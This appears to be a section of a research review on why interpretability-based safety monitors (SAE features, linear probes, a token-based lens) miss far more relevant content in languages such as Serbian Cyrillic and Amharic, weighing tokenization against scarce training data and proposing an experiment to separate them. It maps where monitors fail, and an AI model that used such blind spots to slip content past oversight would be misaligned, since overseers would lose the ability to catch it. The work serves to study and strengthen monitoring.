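In Karne's tests of SAE features in English and Serbian, features at the deepest layer tested missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and 34.6% of the same content in Serbian Cyrillic. Given 1,000 relevant passages in English and the same 1,000 in Serbian Cyrillic, a monitor that relied on a feature with these miss rates would miss 73 in English and 346 in Serbian.

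A monitor usually has more than one chance to catch a problem in a conversation. If each case had three relevant passages and the misses were independent, the monitor would miss all three in about 0.4 of 1,000 English cases and 41 of 1,000 Serbian ones. The gap would shrink from 273 to 41 misses per 1,000 cases, but the monitor would be about a hundred times as likely to miss a Serbian case as an English one, up from about five times. Real misses are probably not independent, since a feature that fails on one Serbian sentence about a topic may well fail on the next. If so, more passages would help less than this calculation suggests.

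These rates don't transfer directly to harmful content. Harmful requests may use slang, informal spelling or a mixture of languages, unlike Karne's professionally translated news and travel texts. The rates are also averages over many features, so a feature for threats could do much better or worse. Karne's way of selecting features exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian. News sentences also don't test for false alarms on harmless text that sounds dangerous, where the probes had the most trouble.

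### Do token-based tools lose more than probes?

Testing the second premise requires running a probe and a token readout on the same prompts in several languages, and none of these studies did that. Results from different studies are hard to compare. Karne's gap of 27 percentage points is a miss rate for labelled features, while the drop of 0.416 in Amharic is a change in a probe's AUC. The studies also use different models, texts and concepts, and SAE features aren't strictly tied to tokens.

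The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. A J-lens monitor would probably do badly with a list of Amharic words, but it might not with a list of English words, if the model represents an Amharic threat well enough for *threat* to rank highly in the middle layers.

The evaluation-awareness experiment by Donnelly and colleagues is also a reason for caution. In English, the J-lens with longer word lists did at least as well as the best linear probe. A token-based tool may therefore start from a level similar to a probe's, but Donnelly and colleagues did not measure how much performance either tool lost in another language. The premise is plausible for monitors that depend on words in the target language, but it is otherwise untested.

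### Tokenization or scarce data?

The third premise is the hardest to test because poor tokenization and scarce data usually go together. Developers often build tokenizers from the same kind of text they use to train the model, so a language with little text tends to get both few tokens of its own and little training. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that safety training transfers badly because splitting leaves safety concepts only loosely bound across tokens.

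Balani and Panda compared the two explanations. On Qwen, the drop in AUC between their easy and hard tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of tokens per English word. With only nine languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. A language's resource level predicted the drop after they controlled for translation quality, but not reliably once they also controlled for token count. Token count wasn't a reliable predictor either when they controlled for the other two.

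Hindi and Amharic take similar numbers of tokens per English word on Qwen (5.34 and 5.16), yet the AUC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and by 0.416 in Amharic. Telugu takes the most tokens, at 8.19, but its AUC fell by almost exactly as much as that of Swahili, which takes fewer tokens and uses Latin script. Heavy splitting is therefore neither enough to cause a large drop nor necessary for one, though it could still make a drop worse.

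Yoo and colleagues studied more languages, and their results suggest that training data affects the assistant axis more than tokenization does. After they controlled for each language's share of Common Crawl, tokens per character no longer predicted the length of the axis. It still predicted how closely the axis matched the English one, though less strongly than in the raw data. Tokenization may therefore still affect monitors that use an English direction in other languages, since they depend on that match.

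Weak comprehension may be the simplest explanation for some of the failures. To check their intervention, Aziz and colleagues gave their three models four-option exam questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that understands so little Amharic might recognize that a prompt is about weapons but not whether the question is innocent. It would then pass the easy test and fail the hard one, regardless of its tokenizer. The exam format could also have lowered the scores, so this evidence is only suggestive.

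A study could find that splitting words into more tokens harms or helps a model depending on which languages it includes. *TokEval* (2026) compared tokenizers by how well models predicted text. In the 31 languages that the models had trained on, finer splitting correlated with worse predictions. The correlation reversed across 215 languages, most of which neither the models nor the tokenizers had trained on.

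The effects of token splitting and limited training text may also depend on each other. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting dates into more pieces correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.58) but had almost no relation to accuracy in English or Chinese. If safety concepts behave the same way, heavy splitting would do little harm in languages with plenty of training text and much more in the others. The harm could not then be attributed to just one of the two causes.

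Regmi and colleagues also found, with Nepali, that a tokenizer fault can look exactly like a lack of data. They warn that people who make this mistake spend money collecting text that can't help. The fault affects languages written with vowel signs, and Arabic and Hebrew when writers include the vowel marks, but not languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. A researcher who compared only resource levels would attribute its effects to scarce data. The third premise therefore remains unproven, and current evidence suggests that data and comprehension are the larger causes.

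### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would hold the language fixed and change one factor at a time. It could work like this:

1. Train small models on English plus one other language, such as Nepali. Make the other language either 1% or 10% of the text.
2. For each share, train one model with a tokenizer that keeps common words whole and another with one that splits them finely. Both should see the same text. Because finer splitting makes the text longer in tokens, the models will need different amounts of compute, so a second comparison at equal compute would be useful.
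3. Write matched prompts in both languages. Each harmful prompt needs a harmless partner with similar wording. Native speakers should write half of the pairs in each language and translate them into the other, so that neither language consists only of translations.
4. Ask the models simple questions about the same prompts, to measure how well they understand them.
5. Run several tools on the same vectors: the J-lens with English words, the J-lens with words in the other language, labelled SAE features, a probe on the last token and a probe that uses every token. Report each tool's AUC, and its miss rate with thresholds set on English and on the other language.

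The quantity of interest for the second premise is how much more a token-based tool loses than a probe does when only the tokenizer changes:

$$\text{extra loss} = (A^{\text{lens}}_{\text{whole}} - A^{\text{lens}}_{\text{split}}) - (A^{\text{probe}}_{\text{whole}} - A^{\text{probe}}_{\text{split}})$$

Here $A$ is the AUC for each tool and tokenizer. Suppose finer splitting lowers the J-lens from 0.85 to 0.70 and the probe from 0.92 to 0.88. The J-lens's extra loss is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, which would come from its dependence on tokens. The probe's loss of 0.04 would suggest that splitting also weakens the representation or makes it harder to read. If both tools lost much more when the data share fell from 10% to 1% than when the tokenizer changed, scarce data would be the main cause. Testing all four combinations of tokenizer and data share would also show whether splitting does more harm when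 data is scarce.

Small models may not have a usable concept of harm, so the first version of this test might need a simpler distinction, such as a threat versus an offer. Researchers could run a less controlled version on existing large models. Mehta and colleagues found that a language's script is a better predictor than its resource level of how finely the Qwen3 tokenizer splits it. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, take more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't. Including all four would partly separate the effects of splitting from those of training. Researchers could also add whole-word tokens for a language to an existing model and rerun the same probes, as Balani and Panda suggest.

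Either version needs more prompts than the current studies used. With 450 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Swahili on the hard test was about ±0.06. Narrowing that to ±0.02 would take about nine times as many prompts, or roughly 4,000 per language.
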